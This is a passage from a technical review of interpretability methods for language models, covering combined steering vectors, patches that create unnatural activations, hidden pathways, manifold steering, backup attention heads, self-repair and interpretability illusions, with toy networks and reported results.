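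The researchers suggest that vectors combine well when they are close to orthogonal. The language and compliance vectors had cosine similarities near zero, while the language and brevity vectors overlapped slightly. But that overlap appeared in late layers, and the researchers added the vectors in early and middle layers. They scored only the targeted attributes and the answers' relevance and coherence, so the experiment provides no evidence about side effects on anything else.

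### Letting the strength depend on the context

In October 2026, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, tested a method that doesn't treat the vectors as independent. It keeps each vector's direction fixed but gives it a gate, a small linear function that sets the strength from the current activation x:

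strength = w·x + b

They combined nine languages with 14 behavioural directions, such as formal or humorous, to make 126 pairs. Averaged over nine models, plain addition scored 49.6 out of 100 for expressing both attributes in a relevant answer, compared with 48.2 for ORBIT and 72.4 for prompting. Gates trained separately for each attribute scored 64.8, and gates trained together scored 82.5.

The difference between the last two scores is evidence that the edits interact. A gate trained alone is not trained on activations that another vector has already changed. After joint training in Llama 3.1 8B, the two gates in a pair were active together more strongly, and the share of cases in which they had the same sign fell from 71% to 39%. Although the directions were nearly orthogonal, the best strength for one vector depended on the other. Some of the improvement may simply come from the training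 data, because only joint training used example answers that showed both attributes.

The low score for plain addition doesn't refute Kang and colleagues, who used one selected layer per vector. Gurgurov and colleagues added each vector at every layer with the same strength. Nobody has yet compared the two versions on the same pairs.

Gurgurov and colleagues also measured knowledge and reasoning, which the steering did not target, using four tests on two Llama models. Average accuracy was 70.7% without steering, 62.3% with one added vector and 41.6% with two. The loss from two vectors was 29 points, compared with about 17 if two losses of 8.4 points were additive. With jointly trained gates, accuracy was 63.9%.

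This doesn't necessarily contradict the additivity that Mueller and colleagues found, since effects can add up in log-odds without adding up in accuracy. But a developer can't add up the accuracy losses measured for each vector alone to predict the combined loss. The same may be true of refusal. None of these three studies of combined vectors measured refusal when it wasn't a target, so it's unknown whether a German vector and a formality vector together weaken it more than their separate effects would suggest.

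## Edits that create activations the network never produces

An edit can go wrong even along a good direction, because the edited activation may be unlike any the network produces on real inputs. Patching only copies values the network computed, but it carries the same risk, as the 31 February example showed.

### Which patches are safe

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues give an example. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and natural activations fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. Two natural activations on the edge of the disc are c + (r, 0) and c + (0, r). A patch that takes the first number from the first activation and the second number from the second gives c + (r, r). This point is √(r² + r²), or about 1.41r, from the centre, so it lies well outside the disc, even though each of its numbers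 occurs in a natural activation.

In this example, only about 9% of patches land outside the disc when the two activations are drawn uniformly at random from it.

Grant and colleagues also prove that patching coordinates between natural activations always gives another natural activation exactly when the coordinates combine freely. This means that every combination of the values they take occurs in some natural activation. Any such combination can be built by starting from a natural activation with the desired first value, then patching in each remaining value from a natural activation that has it. If every patch gives a natural activation, the final combination is natural too.

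A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The only convex sets that meet the condition are boxes with sides parallel to the patched axes, which in two dimensions means upright rectangles. Discs, ellipses and tilted rectangles fail. Some non-convex sets also meet the condition, such as the four corners of an upright square, which two on-or-off features might form. Distributed alignment search rotates the axes before it patches, so it could align them with the sides of a tilted rectangle, but no rotation makes a disc meet the condition.

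To find out whether this happens in language models, Grant and colleagues compared edited activations with the natural activations that the edits should have reproduced. They measured the difference with the earth mover's distance, the average distance the points in one set would have to move to match another set. They tested three methods: adding a difference of averages, rewriting activations with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and swapping variables with distributed alignment search. All three produced activations further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was. This was true even of methods whose edits usually changed behaviour as intended. Grant and colleagues don't take this as proof that the methods are invalid.

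The SAE test didn't change any features, so its activations differed from natural ones only because the SAE reconstructs activations approximately. Setting a feature while keeping the part the SAE failed to reconstruct avoids this error, but it can still create an unnatural combination of features.

### Hidden pathways

For a researcher, the danger is that the network gives the expected answer by an unusual route. Grant and colleagues use the term "hidden pathway" for any part of a network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after an edit. Their example is a small network that takes an activation of four numbers and computes three units:

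unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the units. A positive score means class A, and zero means class B. There are only four natural activations, two in each class. The average of class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and that of class B is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the vector that should turn B into A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The table shows the result of adding it to the two B activations.

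| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The vector changes the answer to A in both edits, but through different units. The first edit works only by switching on unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. Someone who used this edit to study how the network recognises class A would learn about a unit that plays no part in it. The second edit works through unit 1, which the network does use for class A.

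Grant and colleagues suggest checking the result by moving the edited activation to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations. The score then falls to zero, which they take as confirmation that the original effect came from the hidden pathway. In this example, however, the check proves little. For both edits, the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of class A. The network gives that average a score of 0, so it would put it in class B. The check therefore also undoes the second edit, which never used unit 3. An average of natural activations can be unnatural, which matters because steering vectors are made of averages.

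In a second example, the answer depends on the sign of h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and h₁ and h₂ are equal on every natural input, so they always cancel. The expression equals 1 for the activation (1, 1, 1, 1) and −1 for (3, 3, −1, −1). Copying only h₂ from the second into the first produces (1, 3, 1, 1), for which the expression equals −1. The answer flips as if h₂ were responsible for it, although h₂ never affects the answer on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical networks.

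An edit can also cause a change that appears only in some contexts. To show this, Grant and colleagues extend the small network with a third class and a number v that represents the context:

score of A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3

score of B = 0.25

score of C = unit 3 + v − 1

The highest score wins, and A wins ties with B. On natural inputs unit 3 is 0, so C can win only if v is above 1.25. After the first edit, unit 3 is 0.5 and the scores are 0.25, 0.25 and v − 0.5, so C wins when v exceeds 0.75. If v is 1, the edit meant to produce A produces C. A researcher who tested the edit only with small values of v would miss this. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change and note that nobody can test an edit in every possible context.

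### When an unnatural activation does no harm

Some departures from natural activations make no difference, such as those in the null space of the next step.

The same can happen when later layers use only the sign of b. Suppose b is usually about 5 when a is high and about 1 when a is low. Copying b = 1 into an activation with a high value of a creates a pair of values that never occurs naturally. The output stays the same because 1 and 5 are both positive, so the patch correctly shows that this change in b has no effect on the answer.

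Whether a departure is harmless depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. Grant and colleagues note that an edit can leave the final output unchanged and still alter what the layers in between compute. Such an edit is misleading if the researcher's claim is about those layers, though it is fine if the claim is only about the output. Sometimes researchers cause the departure on purpose, because testing whether the network ignores a direction requires moving the activation along it.

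The software library *reward-lens* (2026) turns these ideas into an automatic check. It measures how far a patched activation lies from the average natural one, relative to how much natural activations vary in each direction:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ))

Here a is the patched activation, μ is the average and Σ is the covariance matrix. If D is above 2, the library labels the patch harmless when its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference between the two runs, and pernicious otherwise. Both the threshold and the labels are questionable. With this formula, the average of D² over natural activations equals the number of dimensions, so in a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly every natural activation would also exceed 2. The labels depend on the size of the effect, but a successful patch may be supposed to have a large effect, and a dormant change may be present even when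 the effect is small.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a simpler check on steering, patching and noise in the language model Gemma 3. Edited activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, and their lengths changed by at most 10%, about as much as natural activations varied. But most pairs of natural activations had a similarity of at least 0.997, so cosine similarity hardly distinguishes them and could easily miss an unnatural combination of features. The better evidence against general disruption is that edits at other token positions moved the activations about as far without having the same effect.

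### Training patches to stay closer

Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem. Distributed alignment search normally learns its rotation from behaviour alone, so it has no reason to avoid unnatural activations. They added a second training objective, the counterfactual latent loss. For each patch, one collects natural activations from inputs that already have the combination of values the patch is supposed to create. Their average, h_CL, becomes a target for the patched activation ĥ:

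loss = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL)

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this loss a small weight brought patched activations closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate. A second version applies the loss only to the subspaces that hold the variables. Grant and colleagues tested it on artificial activations with two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise. The distance from natural activations along the meaningful dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99% with either kind of training.

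Grant and colleagues also learned rotations on one group of classes and tested them on another. Rotations that had produced more natural patches in training tended to be more accurate on the new classes. An increase of 0.1 in the distance from natural activations was associated with a drop of about 3 percentage points in accuracy. These results come from 30 training runs on artificial data, some with the new loss and some without, so they may partly reflect other differences between the training methods.

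The loss reduces every departure from the activations the network normally produces, harmful or not, and a smaller departure can still activate a hidden pathway. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026) makes this criticism and builds test cases where the harmful edits are known, so that researchers can score methods for detecting them.

The method is also limited in what it can fix because it needs natural examples of the combination that the patch creates. If no input produced that combination, there would be no target. The dataset for the language model contained few such examples, so Grant and colleagues had to generate an extra input for every patch.

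### Features that lie on a circle

The disc example is more realistic when a feature is curved. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days follow at equal steps of about 51 degrees, then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43).

Patching one coordinate of this circle can produce a point that is not on it. The first coordinate of Monday combined with the second of Wednesday gives (1, 0.97), which is 1.4 times as far from the centre as any day, and closest in angle to Tuesday. Steering with a fixed vector also fails. Adding the vector from Monday to Tuesday, (−0.38, 0.78), to Friday gives (−1.28, 0.35), which is closest to Thursday. The vector that moves Monday forward one day therefore moves Friday back one day. Both coordinates matter, but neither is a feature that one can change separately,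 because moving from one day to another means changing the angle.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, published in May 2026, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues put this into practice. (A manifold is a smooth curve or surface.) They asked Llama 3.1 8B simple questions about days, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They then moved an activation from one answer to another as follows:

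1. Record the activations in a late layer at the last token, and reduce them to the 64 dimensions in which they vary most.
2. Average the activations for each correct answer.
3. Fit a smooth curve through the averages, closed for days and months and open for letters and ages.
4. Replace an activation with 50 successive points along the curve, and record the model's output each time.

For comparison, they also moved along the straight line between the two averages. On a circle, this line cuts through the inside, and halfway between Monday and Thursday it is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre, where no day is clearly represented. Probability passed from each day to the next along the curve, but jumped between days that are far apart along the straight line. Around the middle of the line, words that weren't days sometimes became more probable than any single day.

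Wurgaft and colleagues measured how much the outputs differed from those the model gives without any edit. The table shows the total difference over each path, and a lower total means more natural outputs.

| Task | Along the curve | Along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The comparison was not quite equal. Steering along the curve changed only the 64 chosen dimensions of the prompt's activation, while steering along the straight line replaced the whole activation, erasing whatever else the prompt had contributed. This may explain some of the difference in results.

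A reverse experiment avoids this problem. The researchers specified a natural sequence of outputs and, starting from the straight line, used an optimiser to find activations that would produce it. The resulting path bent towards the curve. On a scale where 1 means that a path lies exactly on the curve, it scored 0.77 for days, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For ages it scored only 0.47, compared with 0.24.

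These results are strong evidence against following a straight line for edits of intermediate strength. They matter less for edits that fully replace the average activation for Monday with the average for Thursday, because both methods end at the average for the chosen answer.

Wurgaft and colleagues also tested whether two properties can be controlled separately on a curved surface. They assigned 25 unrelated words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long sequence of words from a random walk on the grid. The model learned which words were neighbours, and its activations formed a curved sheet. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed the model's predicted position horizontally but not vertically, and moving along the other did the reverse. Moving in a straight line again made the predicted position jump. The edits along the sheet therefore controlled two features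 selectively, although neither feature has a fixed straight direction. However, the researchers supplied the rows and columns when they fitted the sheet, and every row of the grid occurs with every column.

Each of these tasks has a known order, and the answer is a single word that names the concept. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that the side effects of steering in general may come from using the wrong geometry. They leave to future work concepts such as refusal and sycophancy, for which nobody knows the right curve or whether one exists.

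A network can represent values on a curve without using the curve to compute. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) found that the language model Qwen represents numbers on a curve but compares them using a single straight direction. For that task, an edit along the straight direction may change exactly what later layers use, even if it moves the activation off the curve.

### Why the same vector works on some prompts and not on others

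Even when concepts have linear directions, a steering vector can succeed on one prompt and fail on another. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, attribute this to overlap between concepts. The ideal edit for a given prompt is the change in its activation when a request to express the concept is added. This change forms the axis of an imaginary cylinder. A steering vector averaged over many prompts points partly along this axis and partly perpendicular to it.

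Gao and colleagues propose that the sideways part of the push, which they describe within a plane at right angles to the axis, determines how easily the concept appears. In some sectors of the plane, the sideways push contains more of the target concept than of all the others, and the concept appears early. In the other sectors, other concepts dominate and delay or suppress it. The axis and the sectors differ for every prompt.

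They prove that one can calculate the size of the sideways push from the steering vector and the prompt's difference vector, but not whether it falls in a helpful sector, because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same difference. For example, with three directions 120 degrees apart, d₁ and 2d₁ + d₂ + d₃ are the same vector. The full activation and the edit still determine the model's output, so the limit is only on what can be predicted from the difference alone.

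The experiments covered 100 concepts in two small chat models. Reducing the sideways part of the vector made the concept appear only at greater strengths, but kept the text coherent for longer. The hypothesis predicts both effects, but so does a simpler explanation, since removing part of a vector shortens it and so weakens its push.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether pairs of prompts for the same concept need similar steering strengths when their difference vectors are similar. The correlation was −0.034, practically zero. This confirms that difference vectors predict individual outcomes poorly. The result is weaker evidence for the sectors, because noise in measuring the required strength would also lower the correlation.

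Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, published in October, look for the cause in how the model responds to small changes in the steering vector v. They define a loss, L, which is low when the steered model is likely to begin its answer with a chosen word, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. The steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to v. It measures the curvature of the loss, or how quickly its slope changes as v moves in each direction. Directions with very high curvature are called sharp. Azizi and colleagues estimated the 15 sharpest directions from 12 prompts and subtracted them from the steering vector:

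cleaned v = v − (the part of v along the sharp directions)

The sharp part typically made up only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, so the cleaned vector had almost the same direction and length as the original. Yet the cleaned vector worked better in all 25 comparisons of generated text, across three models and three behaviours. The largest differences were in refusal. Qwen refused 78% of harmful requests without steering, and a vector that should have increased refusal lowered it to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer. The cleaned vector raised it to between 88% and 98%. In one case, removing a single direction raised refusal from 44% to 90%.

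Azizi and colleagues also steered with the sharp part alone and reported that it reversed the intended behaviour in all 36 conditions. This is weaker evidence that the sharp part does harm than the improvement after cleaning, because they counted a reversal whenever the wrong word was more probable than the right one, which may already have been true before steering. The reversal rates ranged from 53% to 100%, and random vectors had rates between 60% and 86% in most conditions.

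The cleaned and original vectors lead to nearly the same activation, so both edits must land about equally far from natural activations. Distance alone can't explain why one works so much better than the other. The 15 sharp directions overlapped with the 15 directions in which natural activations vary most about as little as random directions would, so a check based on natural variation could miss the part of an edit that causes trouble.

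### Searching for parts that vary independently

Another approach is to choose the subspaces so that patches are less likely to create unnatural combinations. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, look for subspaces with low mutual information, a measure of how much knowing the value of one reduces uncertainty about the value of another. It is zero only if the subspaces are statistically independent, which means any value that occurs in one can occur with any value that occurs in the other.

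Some features exclude each other. For example, the previous word in a text can't be both "the" and "a", so a network loses little by giving the two overlapping directions. But any word can occur with almost any topic, so the network does better if the directions for the previous word don't overlap with those for the topic. This suggests that each group of mutually exclusive features should have its own subspace, at right angles to the others. A toy network with 12 dimensions and two groups of 20 features did develop this structure.

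Huang and Hahn search for such subspaces in a real network by rotating the activations and dividing the coordinates into blocks. They measure the distance from each activation to its nearest neighbour within each block, and adjust the rotation to reduce these distances. If a block holds one group of features, its values cluster around a few lines, so each has a close neighbour, but if it mixes two groups, the values spread out over all their combinations. They merge any two blocks that still have high mutual information. The method requires no labels and no prior idea of what the subspaces should represent.

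Huang and Hahn tested the result on GPT-2 Small, a language model in which earlier research had traced how certain information flows. They patched one subspace at a time and measured whether the effect came mainly from a single subspace. The score is 0 if all subspaces contribute equally and close to 1 if one contributes everything. Averaged over five tests and three versions of the score, their subspaces scored 0.71, and the best alternative, clusters of SAE features, scored 0.56. But the clusters did better on two of the five tests before any correction for subspace size. Huang and Hahn also report results from the settings that scored best on these same tests, which somewhat inflates their method's scores.

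One experiment on Qwen2.5 1.5B used prompts that contradict facts the model learned in training, such as a prompt claiming that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. Without patching, the model repeated the prompt's claim about 60% of the time. Patching one subspace with activations from a prompt about an invented person raised this to 100%, apparently because the model could no longer use its stored facts about Planck. Disrupting the information from the prompt in the same subspace had no effect. Another subspace showed the opposite pattern, so the stored facts and the information from the prompt were at least partly separable.

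The method assumes that the subspaces are at right angles. Its smallest subspaces had 32 dimensions, so it can't isolate a feature that lies along a single direction, and some of the small subspaces had no clear meaning. Low mutual information between two variables also doesn't guarantee that all their values can occur together, since day and month are nearly independent but February never has a 30th day.

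### Whether staying natural makes features separable

Keeping edits near natural activations helps when a natural activation exists for the desired combination but the edit missed it. On the five-by-five grid, every combination of row and column has a natural activation, and an edit that follows the curved sheet reaches it. The counterfactual latent loss works similarly for variables that combine freely.

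Moving an edited activation back to a natural one can't preserve the edit when the intended combination of values doesn't occur naturally. In the disc example, the nearest natural activation to c + (r, r) is about c + (0.71r, 0.71r). Moving the patched activation there makes it natural again, but the first coordinate loses its intended value and the second no longer keeps its original one. Likewise, any correction that turns 31 February into a real date has to change the day or the month. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* describes a method by Luo and colleagues in which a model trained on natural activations moves steered activations back towards them. The same difficulty arises for this method. If two features don't combine freely, an edit sometimes has to give up either naturalness or selectivity.

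Researchers often find it hard to tell whether a combination of features is impossible or only missing from their data. They can test this by writing a prompt that contains the combination, such as a story that places the Colosseum in Paris, and comparing the network's activation with the patched one. If the two are similar, the patch was a reasonable stand-in for a real input. If no prompt produces a similar activation, the patched network's answer is poor evidence of how the network uses the feature on real inputs.

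## Components that back each other up or act only together

A single edit can also mislead when its effect depends on what other components are doing. To find which parts of a network perform a task, researchers usually edit one component at a time. According to *MIB*, they often score each component by its effect and keep only those above a threshold. They call the remaining components and the connections between them a circuit. This ranking is reliable only if the components' effects add up. If they don't, a component that has a backup scores too low, and components that work only together are each scored as if they alone caused the whole drop in performance.

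### The interaction term

The interaction term measures how far two edits are from additive:

interaction = (effect of editing both) − (effect of editing A alone) − (effect of editing B alone)

Suppose components A and B are both on, and the output is 1 if the network does the task and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows how ablating them affects the output under three possible rules.

| Rule | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate both | Interaction |
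|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Both are needed (AND) | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Each supplies half (sum) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |

When two components back each other up (OR), removing either one alone has no effect, so a researcher who tests one component at a time would discard both, although the task fails without them. When two components act only together (AND), removing either one lowers performance by 1, so the single effects sum to −2, although removing both lowers performance by only 1.

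The result also depends on the direction of patching. If A and B are both on for a clean prompt and both off for a corrupted one, patching corrupted values into the clean run works like ablation, so it misses both components under OR and finds both under AND. Patching clean values into the corrupted run does the reverse. Restoring either component under OR raises the output from 0 to 1, so each appears to account for the full effect, while restoring only one under AND changes nothing because the other is still off.

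In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this difference to classify the connections in a circuit. They search for the circuit both by putting corrupted values into a clean run and by putting clean values into a corrupted run. Connections that matter only in the first search count as AND gates, those that matter only in the second as OR gates, and those that matter in both as ADDER gates, their name for sums.

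One test used GPT-2 Small and the indirect object task, in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing one connection from an OR gate had little effect. Removing two connections from an AND gate did about as much damage as removing one, while in ADDER gates the second removal did clearly more damage. OR gates almost always joined connections from components with the same function, as expected of backups, while AND gates usually joined connections from components with different functions.

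Most search methods patch only corrupted values into clean runs. If such a method removes components one by one, it keeps only the member of an OR pair (two components, either of which is enough) that it tests last, so the circuit depends on the order of testing. With other methods, the circuit depends on random starting values. When one of these methods was used to find circuits of 1,000 connections, two runs differed in about 90 more connections if it patched only corrupted values into clean runs than if it also patched clean values into corrupted runs.

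The counts of each gate type are less informative because they vary with the search method. One method found AND, OR and ADDER connections in nearly equal numbers, while another found mostly ADDER connections. The labels also depend on both searches keeping about the same number of connections. If one search keeps many more, some ADDER connections are mislabeled.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

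The best-known backups come from the same task. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who first mapped its circuit, identified the three main attention heads that copy the correct name to the output. When they ablated these heads, other heads compensated.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backup heads compensate. In the intact model, the logit of the correct name was 2.57 higher than that of the other name. With the three main heads ablated, it was still 2.29 higher, and the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, so the interaction was strongly negative, as it is for a logical OR.

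To check that the backups were responsible, Gong and colleagues ablated the three main heads while holding the backups at their normal outputs. The difference between the two names fell by a further 0.57, only about half of the 1.11 rise in the backups' direct contribution, so other parts of the network presumably compensated for some of the rest.

### How complete and how general self-repair is

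In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing its output with outputs from other prompts. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less.

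In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a straight-line fit to the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in compensation. The Chinchilla model had these backups even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. So dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected as the cause, can't be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues warned that a network is more likely to compensate for the ablation of more important components, which would make a ranking based on ablation least accurate near the top.

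Later work found self-repair to be widespread but less orderly. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text in several families of models. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct contribution, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

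Part of this self-repair comes from a step called LayerNorm rather than from backup components. Before the final matrix, LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the stream, so LayerNorm then scales up everything that remains. This made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, a figure that Rushing and Nanda treat as a rough guide.

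They are only moderately worried about self-repair when identifying circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and stay near the top even if self-repair hides much of their effect. If one head matters 20 times as much as another and self-repair hides 70% of its effect, its measured effect is still six times the other's. Borderline components are more likely to be wrongly included or left out. The problem can be worse on narrow tasks. In the indirect object task, removing the three main heads reduced the difference between the two names' scores by only 11%.

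### Backups and counterweights

Some apparent self-repair happens because a component stops opposing the answer. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, leaving a net 0.3. Ablating the early component also stops the later one from subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, even though no other component has replaced the missing 0.7.

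The interaction term doesn't distinguish this case from a true backup. Ablating only the later component raises the logit by 0.7, and ablating both lowers it by 0.3, so the interaction is

−0.3 − (−0.3) − 0.7 = −0.7

which has the same sign as under OR. Yet every step in the example is linear. The effects fail to add up because the later component receives the output of the earlier one, so ablating it also removes its response to the first ablation. Two edits at the same layer can't interact in this way. This may be one reason why the sparse autoencoder edits that Mueller and colleagues tested were almost perfectly additive.

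Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They call components that oppose a signal "counterweights". In four models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that accounted for just over half of the verdict. They changed the signal in these neurons step by step, from its normal value to the value for the opposite verdict, and measured how much 81 later components contributed at each step.

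The contributions of 68 components changed roughly in proportion to the signal, whereas a backup that switches on only after a failure would show no change at first and then a rise. Of the 68, 52 counteracted the signal and 16 reinforced it. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the response, far less than Rushing and Nanda's results might suggest.

The evidence for a straight line is limited because it comes from only five signal strengths within the normal range. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well. They also studied mainly one task and chose components whose directions were linked to words about truth or falsehood.

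On the indirect object task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. This fits what Gong and colleagues measured better than their description of the backups as "dormant" does. The backups already contributed 0.57 before any ablation, and their response grew as Gong and colleagues removed more of the main heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a similarly gradual change in Pythia-410M. As the experimenters removed ten heads one at a time, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress the answer almost stopped suppressing it.

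Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, many layers partly cancel what the previous layer has just added, even when nobody edits the network. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer cancel it more strongly. They suggest, but did not test, that steering may need large vectors to overcome this correction. The pattern was absent in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads there.

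### Steering instead of ablation

Redundancy can also affect which method researchers choose. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare a chat model's default assistant character with the personas it plays. They decided not to ablate features, for two reasons. An autoencoder may split one feature into several, so removing one leaves the others in place. The model also uses the same information at more than one token, so it can recover what an ablation removes at one of them. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they already associated with it.

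They therefore added and subtracted each feature's direction at twice the feature's highest observed activation. A duplicate elsewhere in the network doesn't hide the effect of this change. But adding a feature where it was absent resembles patching a clean value into a corrupted run, so it can miss a feature that works only together with another.

Steering can also make an irrelevant direction look meaningful. Danilov and colleagues tested 50 random directions in each of three layers, and between 40% and 72% of them had effects consistent enough to pass the same test. Most of these effects formed no coherent pattern across different kinds of prompt. None of the random directions made the model act more like the assistant, so the results about assistant features are better supported than a claim based only on passing the test.

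### The cost of testing combinations

The most direct remedy is to ablate all the suspected components together. This shows whether the network needs at least one of them, but the researcher has to know which components to include. Testing every pair avoids that problem, but n components form n(n−1)/2 pairs, or 10,296 for the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Pairwise tests would still miss three components that can each perform the same function alone, and testing every group of three heads would take 487,344 tests.

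Gong and colleagues' method takes less computation if part of the circuit is already known. They remove the known part and then measure how much more each remaining head matters than it did in the intact model. In the OR example, ablating B has no effect while A is present and an effect of −1 once A is gone. The difference is exactly the interaction term. If the known part contains several heads, the difference combines all the interactions, pairwise or higher-order, between them and the head being tested. Each prompt requires two runs per head plus two shared runs, for a total of 284 runs to test the other 141 heads in GPT-2 Small.

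This method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, which did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the method depends on starting with the right heads. It was also much less accurate in a broader test of four mechanisms, where the average rank correlation between a head's score and how much repair it carried out was 0.12.

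Another option is Neuron Shapley, a 2020 method that Gong and colleagues discuss, which averages a component's effect over many subsets of the others. Researchers can test only a sample of these subsets, since 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³. Under both OR and AND, A and B each score −0.5, and the scores sum to the correct total of −1. Because the scores are the same in both cases, a researcher can't tell from them whether B is a substitute for A or needs A to work. To find out, the researcher still has to ablate the two separately and together.

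## Patches that work through a pathway the network does not normally use

Backups can make an important component look unimportant. Subspace patching can produce the opposite error, in which a direction seems to carry a feature although the network doesn't use that direction for the task. Makelov and colleagues described this error in 2023 and called it an interpretability illusion. The inventors of distributed alignment search replied that it is not an illusion.

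### How two unrelated directions can pass for a feature

A patch along a direction v changes the output only if the two inputs differ along v and later layers respond to movement along v. Makelov and colleagues point out that v can get these properties from two unrelated directions:

- a disconnected direction, along which the inputs differ but which lies in the null space of everything that follows
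- a dormant direction, along which natural activations hardly vary but which would change the output if something moved the activation along it

Patching along the disconnected direction or the dormant direction alone has no effect on the output, but patching along their sum can change it a lot. The inputs differ along the sum because they differ along the disconnected direction. The patch moves the activation along the whole sum by that amount, and the movement along the dormant direction changes the output.

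Their toy network turns one input x into three hidden numbers and then into one output:

h = x(1, 0, 1)

y = (0, 2, 1)·h = 2h₂ + h₃

Since h₂ is always 0 and h₃ always equals x, the network simply outputs its input. The first hidden number is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries x to the output. Now patch from a run on x′ into a run on x along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The runs differ by (x′ − x)/√2 along v, so the patch adds (x′ − x)/2 to each of the first two numbers:

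patched h = ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

y = 2(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′

With x = 1 and x′ = 5, the patched activation is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5. Patching h₃ alone also gives 5, so a researcher can't tell from the output which of the two directions carries x. But the first patch leaves h₃ at its old value of 1 and changes the output through h₂, which is 0 on every input when the network runs unpatched.

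A patch that mixes the disconnected and dormant directions equally transfers half of the difference along the disconnected direction to the dormant one. Makelov and colleagues prove that this is the most a patch can transfer, and that only an equal mix achieves it.

### The experiment in GPT-2 Small

They looked for the illusion in a real model using the indirect object task. According to Kevin Wang and colleagues, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 Small record whether the repeated name came first or second, and the three main name-copying heads use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups but seemed to contribute little.

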